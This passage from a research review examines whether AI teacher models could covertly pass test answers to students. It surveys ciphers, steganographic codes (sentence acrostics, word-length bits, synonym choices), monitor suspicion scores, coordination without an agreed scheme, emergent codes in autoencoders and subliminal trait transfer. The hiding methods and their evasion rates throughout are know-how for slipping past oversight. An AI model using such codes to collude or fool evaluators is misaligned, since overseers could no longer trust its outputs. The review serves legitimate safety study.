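The first factor on the right is 1 for the true original and 0 for every other sentence, so the second factor makes no difference to a perfect decoder. A model that has only partly learned the cipher gives some weight to several candidates, and the second factor gives an advantage to the one that reads most like ordinary English. For example, GPT-4 decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users".

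A teacher model would have to encode the test data, and GPT-4 was no better at encoding than at decoding. It correctly encoded 21% of the likely sentences in ROT-13 and 11% of the unlikely ones.

GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers better when it could work step by step. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave it seven-letter words encoded at all 25 possible shifts. It scored zero at most shifts when it had to answer directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding letter by letter. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since it was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. Accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 26% for nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw" to 70% for common words such as "mariner".

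OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored higher but showed the same pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that it decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely.

Many other models of that period were much weaker. On the ROT-13 part of *CipherBank* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored 12.6% and Mixtral-8x22B less than 1%, even with an improved prompt. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, but most models scored close to zero on complex ciphers.

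These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, when even the smaller commercial models could read standard encodings almost without error. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash on texts containing phrases in Base64 and hexadecimal, two common ways of rewriting text as letters and digits. Each model recovered at least 86 of the 87 Base64 phrases and at least 53 of the 56 hexadecimal ones.

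### Reasoning in a cipher

Translating ciphered text is easier for models than reasoning in a cipher. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo and colleagues found that models' mathematics accuracy dropped when they reasoned in cipher, even with ciphers they could translate accurately into English. Models did better with well-known ciphers such as ROT-13 than with obscure ones.

In 2025, Fang and Marks needed a model that reasoned in ROT-13 for their work on reading a model's internal activations. They first tried prompting Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models with a simple question, "What is the capital of Hawaii?" One prompt included a table of letters and the example answer "Cnevf" (Paris) for France. None of the four models produced legible ROT-13, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, could.

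Fang and Marks then fine-tuned another open-weight model on 85,500 examples with the reasoning converted to ROT-13. The training took about 25 hours on five GPUs. They tested the model on 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space (Sally Ride) was born. In its ciphered reasoning, the model correctly identified the person 73.5% of the time and the state 83.7% of the time. A model's failure when prompted is therefore weak evidence that it could not learn the skill with modest training.

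Models appear to be getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that they were still poor at it in a post called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The UK's AI Security Institute also found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

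For test data, this matters mainly to the student, since the teacher already has the answers. A student that finds CNEVF in its notes can decode it letter by letter in its visible reasoning, but an evaluator who reads that reasoning will see the decoding. To avoid notice, the student would have to decode the word without writing out the steps, which is how GPT-4 did worst, or write the steps in a form the evaluator cannot follow.

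### Hiding a phrase in an ordinary answer

A word written in cipher is easy to spot. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) asked models to hide short messages in normal-looking answers instead. Under ordinary conditions, the 2025 models could not do this without a monitor noticing. They could succeed when they had a private scratchpad and had agreed on an encoding scheme.

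Tailor and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash with the prompt and messages from that work. One instance of the model received an everyday request, an encoding rule and a phrase to hide, which had one to four words and at most 20 characters. It could reason privately before answering. A second instance of the same model then received the answer and the rule and tried to recover the phrase. Each model wrote 400 answers under each of six rules.

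Two of the rules determine where the message goes. Under one, the first letters of successive sentences spell the phrase, and under the other, the first letters of every other sentence do. The remaining rules determine only how the phrase is encoded (Base64, hexadecimal, binary or a fixed letter substitution), so the writer has to decide how to fit the result into its answer. The table gives the share of phrases that the second instance recovered.

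| Rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence initials | 79% | 61% | 99% |
| Alternate initials | 72% | 9% | 95% |
| Base64 | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| Hexadecimal | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| Binary | 5% | 13% | 83% |
| Letter substitution | 38% | 72% | 88% |
| All six | 59% | 53% | 89% |

Not all of these successes are steganography. In 329 of its 400 Base64 answers, GPT-5.4-mini included the encoded string itself, which is as conspicuous as CNEVF. It scored 9% on alternate initials because 337 of its 400 answers were too short. A phrase of $L$ letters needs at least $2L-1$ sentences under that rule.

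Gemini's binary answers are the most surprising. None of them contained a string of zeros and ones, yet a second Gemini recovered 83% of the phrases. Tailor and colleagues found that in 158 texts, nearly all of them Gemini's, the phrase could be reconstructed from the lengths of the words, with an even number of letters standing for 0 and an odd number for 1. One answer about sport began as follows:

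| Word | That | old | union | was | soon | made | the | first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bits 01110011 are the standard code for the letter "s", and the 96 words of the passage encode "serene lakes". In another 163 texts, words beginning with A to M stood for one bit and words beginning with N to Z for the other. Tailor and colleagues do not claim to know that Gemini chose these codes deliberately. But chance matches are unlikely, because they searched 1,500 texts for the wrong phrase and never found it.

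At one bit per word, the answer key to the 500-question test would fit in 1,000 words, but at Gemini's eight words per letter, it would take 4,000.

### From short phrases to an answer key

The models might not do as well with an answer key, because the hidden phrases were meaningful English and the reader knew roughly how long they were. Tailor and colleagues tested how much this helped by editing Gemini's texts to change the hidden phrase. Gemini read the new phrase in 48 of 49 cases when they replaced the whole phrase, but when they changed a single letter, it read the altered phrase in only 4 of 58 cases and returned the original in 44. For example, given "crops in pous", it answered "crops in pots".

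Gemini therefore does read the code, but it also seems to correct what it reads towards plausible English, much as GPT-4 did with ROT-13. Tailor and colleagues could not tell whether it does this while extracting the letters or afterwards. This correction can make a badly encoded phrase readable. In the two tests with sentence initials, the reader recovered 294 phrases in which the writer had misplaced at least one letter. The correction does not help with an answer key, because an answer key is very unlikely text.

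However, an answer key can still help if some of its letters are wrong. GPT-5.4-mini placed every sentence initial correctly in only 210 of 400 texts, but on average 78% of the letters were in the right position. If the model encoded an answer key equally well and the student read the letters accurately, the student would score at least 78%, almost twice the 40% it gets without notes in the example of the 500-question test.

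For small student models, reading a hidden message may be a bigger obstacle than writing one. Tailor and colleagues also tested three open-weight models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1-8B wrote 82 texts in which the sentence initials correctly spelled the phrase and the phrase appeared nowhere else, but it could read none of them, although it had the rule. Qwen3-4B read 44% of 66 such texts. Overall, the two Llama models recovered 5% and 9% of their messages, mostly because they had written the phrase openly in the answer.

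Qwen did better with a simpler code, which hides four bits in four choices between near-synonyms: "likely" or "probably", "suggests" or "indicates", "reason" or "explanation", and "concise" or "specific". Gemini recovered all 400 of these messages, Claude 99%, Qwen 91% and GPT-5.4-mini 76%. Llama 3.2-3B recovered 7%, about the same as guessing (one in sixteen).

### How suspicious the texts look

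Tailor and colleagues had models act as monitors and rate the texts for suspicious content from 0 to 10, without knowing the rule or the message. They then compared each coded text's rating with those of ordinary answers from the model that wrote it. The monitor rated Gemini's word-length coded text as more suspicious in 98% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The figure was 72% for the code based on the two halves of the alphabet, where 50% would mean that the monitor could not tell coded texts from ordinary ones.

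Gemini's answers in the synonym code passed easily, with an average suspicion score of 0.47, compared with 2.47 for its ordinary answers. Its answers with alternate initials also looked less suspicious than ordinary ones in about three quarters of comparisons. In both cases the ordinary answers were replies to other requests, which may explain some of the difference. The ratings show only that the texts passed a reader who was not looking for a particular code. Anyone who checked the first letters of the sentences would have found the phrase.

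The synonym code's four bits are enough for two multiple-choice answers, so a teacher would need 250 separate responses to pass on the whole test. With alternate initials, a text of 39 sentences can carry 20 answers, so 25 such texts would be enough, but every second sentence would begin with A, B, C or D. A teacher could avoid this by letting several initials stand for each option, but the student would need to know a more complicated rule.

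### Writing a code and running one

All of these scores depend on models working letter by letter in their own words, which is where they make most of their mistakes. Tailor and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini 12 texts containing messages in Gemini's word-length code, explained the code, and marked where each message began and ended. Neither model extracted the bits correctly from any of the texts, because neither could reliably count the letters. When the researchers supplied the correct bits, GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 12 phrases and Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded 11.

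An agent that can run programs can encode an unlikely answer key as accurately as a common sentence, because a few lines of code can count letters without error and Python's standard library includes ROT-13. In their study of o1-preview, McCoy and colleagues suggested that modules for running Python might overcome the models' sensitivity to probability.

Software can also carry out the more secure methods that choose each word according to the model's own probabilities. According to *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026), its direct control of word choice allows consistent decoding, while prompting limits how reliably a message comes through. In *Tool use enables undetectable steganography in multi-agent LLM systems* (2026), Rippin and colleagues similarly find that agents can send each other undetectable hidden messages when they can use tools.

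For a teacher that works as an agent, the recovery rates above are therefore a lower limit. The student often has less freedom. If it takes the test without tools, it has to decode the message itself and can't use a code that only a program can read. Running code to encode a message also leaves a record, such as a call to a ROT-13 function, that an evaluator can find if they keep the teacher's logs. An encoding that the model works out internally leaves no such record.

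### Without an agreed scheme

In most of these tests, the researchers gave the writer and the reader the same rule. A teacher and student in an evaluation may not have agreed on a rule beforehand, but they could still succeed if both happened to pick the same one. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a time or place may both go to the main train station at noon.

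Gemini's binary code is partly an example of this. The rule required both instances to use binary digits but did not specify how to put them into prose, and the reader still worked out the writer's method. Other models mostly did not work it out. Given the same 158 texts containing the word-length code, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave the models no rule for signalling. A sender received two words, one marked as the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate instance of the same model read the descriptions and had to name the target. Both instances were told how the game worked. Each of the 300 word pairs was tested twice, with the target swapped, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

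When the sender could write anything, the seven models succeeded on 69% to 100% of pairs, often by writing "this is the target". Shirnin and Kudelya then told the sender to hide its signal and counted a pair as a failure if another model noticed an obvious marker. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92% of pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 64%, while the other five scored between 5% and 39%. Some of the low scores reflect indecision more than an inability to signal. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 23%, often used up its word limit deliberating about how to hide the signal.

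One successful sender wrote a description in which the first letters of the sentences spelled TARGET. The inspecting model let such acrostics through because it was told to flag only explicit markers. The 92% therefore measures signals that a casual reader would miss, and a reader looking for codes would catch more.

A teacher and its student are usually different models, which makes coordination harder. Shirnin and Kudelya paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus with one another on 30 word pairs for which each model had succeeded with a copy of itself. Success fell from 100% to between 40% and 83%, depending on which model sent and which received. Each game also conveyed only one bit, half of what is required to encode the answer to a four-option question.

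The receiver in this game knows that a signal exists, which a student reading study notes normally would not. Shirnin and Kudelya made several informal attempts with a receiver that did not know about the game, and none succeeded. This version is the closest to a teacher acting alone, but they did not test it systematically.

In one experiment, models did look for answers without being told that anyone had left them. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model the same four-question quiz. Each copy's private notes contained the answers to two of the questions. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could know the missing ones from training. All the copies could write on a shared wiki. It had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could open a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt forbade sharing answers and did not mention that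 the other participants were copies of the same model.

With two copies, the arrangement closest to one teacher and one student, a copy that lacked an answer found and used it 17% of the time on average across five models. With 128 copies, it did so 56% of the time. Copies often chose the same title because it was the obvious one. For Qwen3-8B, half of the titles repeated the question's wording. When Tan and colleagues mixed Qwen3-8B with Gemma 3 27B, answers spread less than the results for each model alone would predict, because the two models tended to choose different titles.

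The rule against sharing answers strongly affected some models. In groups of 16, Claude Opus 4.6 never passed on answers when the prompt contained the rule, but did so in 55% of cases without it. Gemma 3 27B passed on answers in 73% of cases despite the rule.

The answers on the wiki were in plain text, so the copies had to agree only on a place, not a code. Agreeing on a code is harder. Tan and colleagues cite work by Rippin and colleagues as evidence that models coordinate less well when they have to settle on one exact steganographic scheme. A model without the key may also fail to break a code. In *Rashid* (2026), a model received enciphered texts in several languages, along with word meanings and example translations. It usually guessed wrongly that the underlying language was English, and it translated from the word meanings instead of breaking the cipher.

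ROT-13 might be an exception. It has no key and is the most familiar shift, so two models choosing a simple cipher could plausibly pick it independently. The question number would be an equally obvious label, as in "ref. 17-CNEVF". Neither the word game nor the wiki experiment tested this combination, but it would be easy to test with a student given no hint that the notes contain anything but French history.

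## Whether training can produce codes between a writer and a reader

The models in these tests had to settle on a code in a single exchange. Training gives a writer and a reader many thousands of exchanges, with a score after each one, so a code could develop gradually without anyone proposing it.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model to write study notes and rewards it according to the student's test score. Nothing in this reward depends on what the notes mean to a person. Let $W$ be the writer, which turns an input into a text, and $R$ the reader, which turns the text into answers. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as ROT-13. If the writer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes and the reader undoes it before reading, then

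$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ W) = R \circ W.$$

The rewriting leaves the answers unchanged, so the score stays the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this for a system in which one model describes another's internal state. But the rewriting changes what an outsider gets from the text, so a high score cannot guarantee that people understand it correctly. The argument also applies to data generators rewarded for their effect on a student's weights, and to metrics that grade explanations by a student's accuracy.

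However, the argument shows only that the reward does not favour plain language over a code. Language models can already write and read ordinary language, whereas a new code is useless until both the writer and the reader have learned it. Training is more likely to produce a code if plain language is at a disadvantage, for example because the text has to be short or the evaluator marks down notes that state the answers.

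### A map that contained the photograph

An early case involved images. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, learns to turn one kind of image into another without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs. The training rewarded realistic images and penalised any difference between an original and the result of a round trip:

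$$\|GFx - x\| + \|FGy - y\|$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a map. Many photographs can correspond to the same map, since a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Those details should be lost on the round trip, but the photographs came back nearly identical. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as solid grey, yet $G$ restored the dots perfectly.

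When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps, they found fine variations in areas that had looked uniform. Adding noise of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to a map changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG ruined the restoration. Smoother noise, which varied over larger patches, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint pixel-level pattern rather than in the visible map.

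The reader, $G$, had also adapted. By adding a faint signal to almost any map, the researchers could make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice, and the signal needed became weaker as training went on. They describe $G$ as cooperating, because it grew more sensitive to faint signals while $F$ was learning to produce them. They warn that any loss function that chains networks together therefore needs care.

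Training strongly rewarded CycleGAN for hiding information, because its maps had to look ordinary but an ordinary map could not hold everything $G$ needed. A similar code is probably harder to learn in text. Training can adjust a pixel slightly in whichever direction helps the reader, but a language model has to choose whole words and usually learns from the scores of the texts it has written.

### Describing a model's activations in words

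Anthropic researchers set up a similar round trip through text in May 2026. They wanted to read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes internally while processing a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ and describes it in a text $z$ of under 500 tokens. The *reconstructor*, $\mathrm{AR}$, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

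$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2.$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

In each training step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from those descriptions. At the same time, reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that led to smaller prediction errors more likely. A code could arise by accident. For example, the verbalizer might happen to mention harbours slightly more often when an activation came from a legal text. The reconstructor would start to associate harbours with law, and the verbalizer would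 then earn a higher reward for mentioning them when the text is legal.

Something like this may have happened in early experiments, in which some runs turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers responded by adding a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model's word probabilities, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

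The descriptions remained readable after the warm start. They became more useful during training, for example for working out a user's occupation from hints in a conversation, but their writing quality declined steadily.

To look for steganography, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, caused much larger drops, which possibly grew late in training. Since both of these changes remove information, the researchers do not count the larger drops as clear evidence of steganography. They conclude that their autoencoders show little evidence of it. They think enough optimisation would probably lead to steganography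 eventually, but they have not seen this in their runs.

These results are good evidence against a code in the word order, the spelling or the choice between synonyms, because translation into French would destroy any of those. They are weaker evidence against a code made of false statements. If "harbour" stood for law, the French word for harbour might work just as well. False statements did help the reconstructor to some extent. Removing claims that contradicted each other made the reconstruction worse, and at least one of any two contradictory claims must be false.

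A false statement can also be informative without any code. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention, but any reader could still infer the general subject from it. To detect a private code, researchers need to test whether a different reader can use the same statements.

### Replacing the reader

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran this test in two small artificial settings, a story and a marketplace. The texts came from templates with blanks, so Dingeto knew the correct description of every activation. Dingeto checked whether each of the verbalizer's statements was true and whether changing only that statement made the reconstruction worse. A false statement that the reconstruction depended on was a possible code.

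Such statements appeared in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto then used a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. For the blanks that carried codes, between 53% and 89% of statements had affected the reconstruction with the original reconstructor, compared with between 8% and 23% with the new one. True statements still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse than the original.

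One of the codes used a blank whose value appeared in the text after the point where Dingeto took the activation. The activation could not contain that value, so the verbalizer had no true value to put there, and the pair used the words for something else. These pairs were first trained on correct descriptions, so a warm start does not always prevent codes.

Dingeto tested a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and got a different result. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a detectable effect on the score. The true share may be higher, since the test often missed information known to be there. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. This autoencoder therefore seems to rely on the general subject of the text, which any reader can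 understand.

Denamganaï compared the reconstructors of two released autoencoders, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B, as readers of the verbalizers' descriptions. Using only a description, each reconstructor had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list in which the other accounts had one or two details wrong. Gemma's reconstructor did about as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's with Gemma's descriptions when the true account kept its original wording. This suggests that Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor share some private conventions, although Qwen's reconstructor comes from a smaller model and may just be a weaker reader.

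Most details of the conversation are missing from the descriptions or wrong in them, and private conventions explain little of this loss. Even the readers that had trained with the verbalizers closed at most 28% of the gap between their score with the wrong description and a perfect score. A separate language model closed 12% of the gap for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, but at least 92% when it read the conversation instead of the description.

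### Rewarding a teacher for a student's understanding

The autoencoders have no answer key to pass on. The reinforcement-learned teachers of Cetin and colleagues are closer to the study-notes case, because the teacher sees the solution to each problem and its reward depends on the student. As described earlier, the reward is $r^{\mathrm{SS}} - \lambda r^{\mathrm{KL}}$. For a question $q$, a solution $s$ and an explanation $t$, the two terms are

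$$r^{\mathrm{SS}} = \operatorname{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}$$

$$r^{\mathrm{KL}} = \operatorname{avg}\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\}, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(t \mid s, q) \,\|\, \pi_s(t \mid q)\big).$$

Here $\pi_s$ stands for the student's probabilities and $\pi_\theta$ for the teacher's. The first term covers the tokens of the solution, and the second term covers those of the explanation. The second term grows when the teacher writes something that makes sense only to a reader who already has the solution. The minimum and maximum keep the effect of a single bad token from being lost in an average over many tokens. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 0.01.

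They trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They then fine-tuned new students on its explanations and tested them on AIME 2024, MATH 500 and GPQA Diamond, three sets of competition mathematics and science questions. The table gives the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter students.

| Source of the explanations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student before fine-tuning) | 39.2 |
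| DeepSeek-R1, with editing | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the minimum and maximum | 47.4 |
| Teacher without the second term | 34.1 |

The small teacher's explanations were better for students than those of DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 100 times its size. They also raised the average score of a student with 32 billion parameters from 53.2 to 73.2, compared with 71.5 for the edited R1 explanations.

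Without the second term, the teacher repeated the solution, and its students ended up worse than before fine-tuning. The researchers saw the problem in the scores because they tested the students on new questions. The same teacher would have looked excellent if they had tested the students on the training problems with the explanation in the prompt. The teacher copied the solutions openly because copying was the easiest way to raise the reward and nothing in the reward favored hiding it.

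The second term penalises text that the student finds surprising, which is only indirectly a penalty on giving away the answer. Suppose the solution is a single letter, A to D, the explanation is 1,000 tokens long, and the student would otherwise be guessing. If the teacher makes the student certain of the letter, $r^{\mathrm{SS}}$ rises by about 1.40. Stating the letter outright adds $\ln 4$, or 1.39, to the divergence at one token, and with the settings above the penalty is

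$$3 \times \left(\frac{1.39}{1000} + 0.01 \times 1.39\right) \approx 0.046.$$

The teacher could instead spread the letter over two word choices that carry one bit each. Each choice would add $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the average would stay the same and the maximum would halve. The penalty would then be $3 \times (1.39/1000 + 0.01 \times 0.69)$, or about 0.025. Both penalties are tiny compared with the gain, and the penalty for the coded version is slightly smaller. The penalty term works better in the actual experiments, where the solutions were complete write-ups and copying one fills the explanation with text the student would not expect.

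The student probably protects this method against new codes. Cetin and colleagues computed the reward with a student that did not change during the teacher's training, so the student could not learn what an unfamiliar pattern of word choices meant. The teacher could gain only from a code the student already knew. Even ROT-13 would have been unreliable, since a much larger Qwen model mostly failed at it in the CipherBank test.

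### What decides whether a code develops

The descriptions an autoencoder is first trained on have a lasting effect. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B starting from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal one, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Reinforcement learning could raise the score without making the descriptions true, so the autoencoder largely kept writing the kind it had started with.

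Longer training gives small accidents more time to turn into conventions. The decline in writing quality in Anthropic's runs may be an early sign of this, but it could also have happened simply because the reward ignored style. In Dingeto's small artificial settings, standard training alone produced codes, even though the pairs started from correct descriptions. The Anthropic researchers have not seen such codes in their much larger models, so it is unclear how much training those models would need to develop them.

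A penalty for leaving normal language slows this process, but its effect depends on which wording it covers. The penalty on the verbalizer applies to all unusual wording, while a ban on particular words leaves every other wording open. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalising parts of a model's visible reasoning can lead it to learn substitute wording. Penalising only explicit answers in study notes could have the same effect.

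Whether a code appears also depends on whether the writer has something true to say that the reader can use. Dingeto changed the training of the model under study so that selected facts were easy to read from its activations. In the artificial settings, new verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same change raised the share of true words from 6% to 44% but did not remove the false wording that the reconstruction relied on. A teacher with an answer key can always state the answers plainly, so it has little use for a code unless something discourages plain answers.

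Finally, a new code needs a reader that can learn it. CycleGAN and the autoencoders trained the writer and reader together, while the reinforcement-learned teachers were trained with a fixed student. Cetin and colleagues suggest training teacher and student together as future work. A code could plausibly develop if a developer did this with test answers in the teacher's prompt, rewarded the student's score on the same test and penalised explicit answers. But the code might help only the student that had trained with the teacher. In Dingeto's artificial settings, most of the coded statements stopped working with a new reader, so an evaluator who gave the teacher's notes to an unrelated student would probably find a much smaller gain.

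## What passes from teacher to student in distillation experiments

A student can learn more from fine-tuning than its training data appears to contain, even when it and the teacher share no code for hiding information. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights so that it imitates the teacher, and these adjustments can also change its behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the data. Researchers have used distillation to pass on large sets of memorised answers, patterns that they chose in advance, and traits such as a liking for owls.

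A teacher needs to convey only 4 bits of information to identify one favourite animal from a list of 16, but up to 1,000 bits to convey the answer key for the 500-question test. A method that reliably passes on the favourite animal could still be far too imprecise for the answer key.

### A liking for owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A typical reply began "285, 574, 384". They threw away every reply that did not fit a strict format, so only numbers remained, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They then asked this student about its favourite animal in many ways.

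The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. This control is necessary because fine-tuning on any data is likely to change a model's answers to questions like "What is your favorite tree?", as *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out.

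Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote program code or reasoned through maths problems. In one experiment, the teacher had been trained on insecure code and had become broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers. They trained a student only on the teacher's maths solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher had the same effect, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

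The filters might have missed some reference to the trait, so Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, put samples of it into a model's prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The prompt result suggests that a student has to train on such data to be affected by it. Study notes that a student only reads during a test would therefore probably not pass on a trait in this way.

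Changing the student model gave stronger evidence against a hidden reference to owls in the numbers. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not those built on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had some general association with owls, Qwen2.5 should have learned it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model.

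### Why imitation can transfer unrelated traits

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each output on the training inputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$.

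If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, its weights change by about

$$\delta = \eta J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta.$$

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the inner product of the two changes:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \Delta^{\mathsf T} J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta = \eta \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on.

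The argument also applies to what the teacher has learned. Suppose $\Delta$ came from one small step of size $\varepsilon$ that reduced some loss $L$, such as the teacher's error on a set of test answers. Then $\Delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L$, and the student's step changes its own loss on those answers by about

$$\nabla L \cdot \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\|J\Delta\|^2 \le 0.$$

A student that imitates a contaminated teacher on lists of numbers should do no worse on the test, and will usually do very slightly better.

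The theorem does not guarantee that the student learns any particular answer. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's training raised both by 1. The first weight affects only how the model continues number sequences, and the second affects only its answer to question 17. Training the student on number sequences raises its first weight by $\eta$ and leaves the second unchanged. The inner product of the student's and teacher's weight changes is $\eta$, so the student has moved towards the teacher, but it has learned nothing about question 17.

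The proof also covers only one tiny training step, in which the student copies the teacher's output values directly. In the owl experiment, the student took many steps and trained on filtered text sampled from the teacher.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested distillation over many training steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no task. The teacher learned the digits using the ten outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to imitate only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student then recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

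The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.0075 but was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed in the helpful direction, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still imitated the spare outputs as well as before. The student's large gain in accuracy had therefore accumulated from many very small improvements.

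The student does not always need the same starting weights as the teacher. In a similar digit experiment in *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random hidden layers, and in some cases a different type of network. The student still learned to recognise digits if its output layers matched the teacher's and there were enough spare outputs. With a new random output layer for the digits, it did no better than guessing.

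Brockers and colleagues also used character datasets with up to 47 classes. The student's accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, although the teacher's stayed high. More complex knowledge was harder to transfer through the same spare outputs, which suggests that hundreds of separate answers would be hard to pass on this way.

### How much detail a trait signal carries

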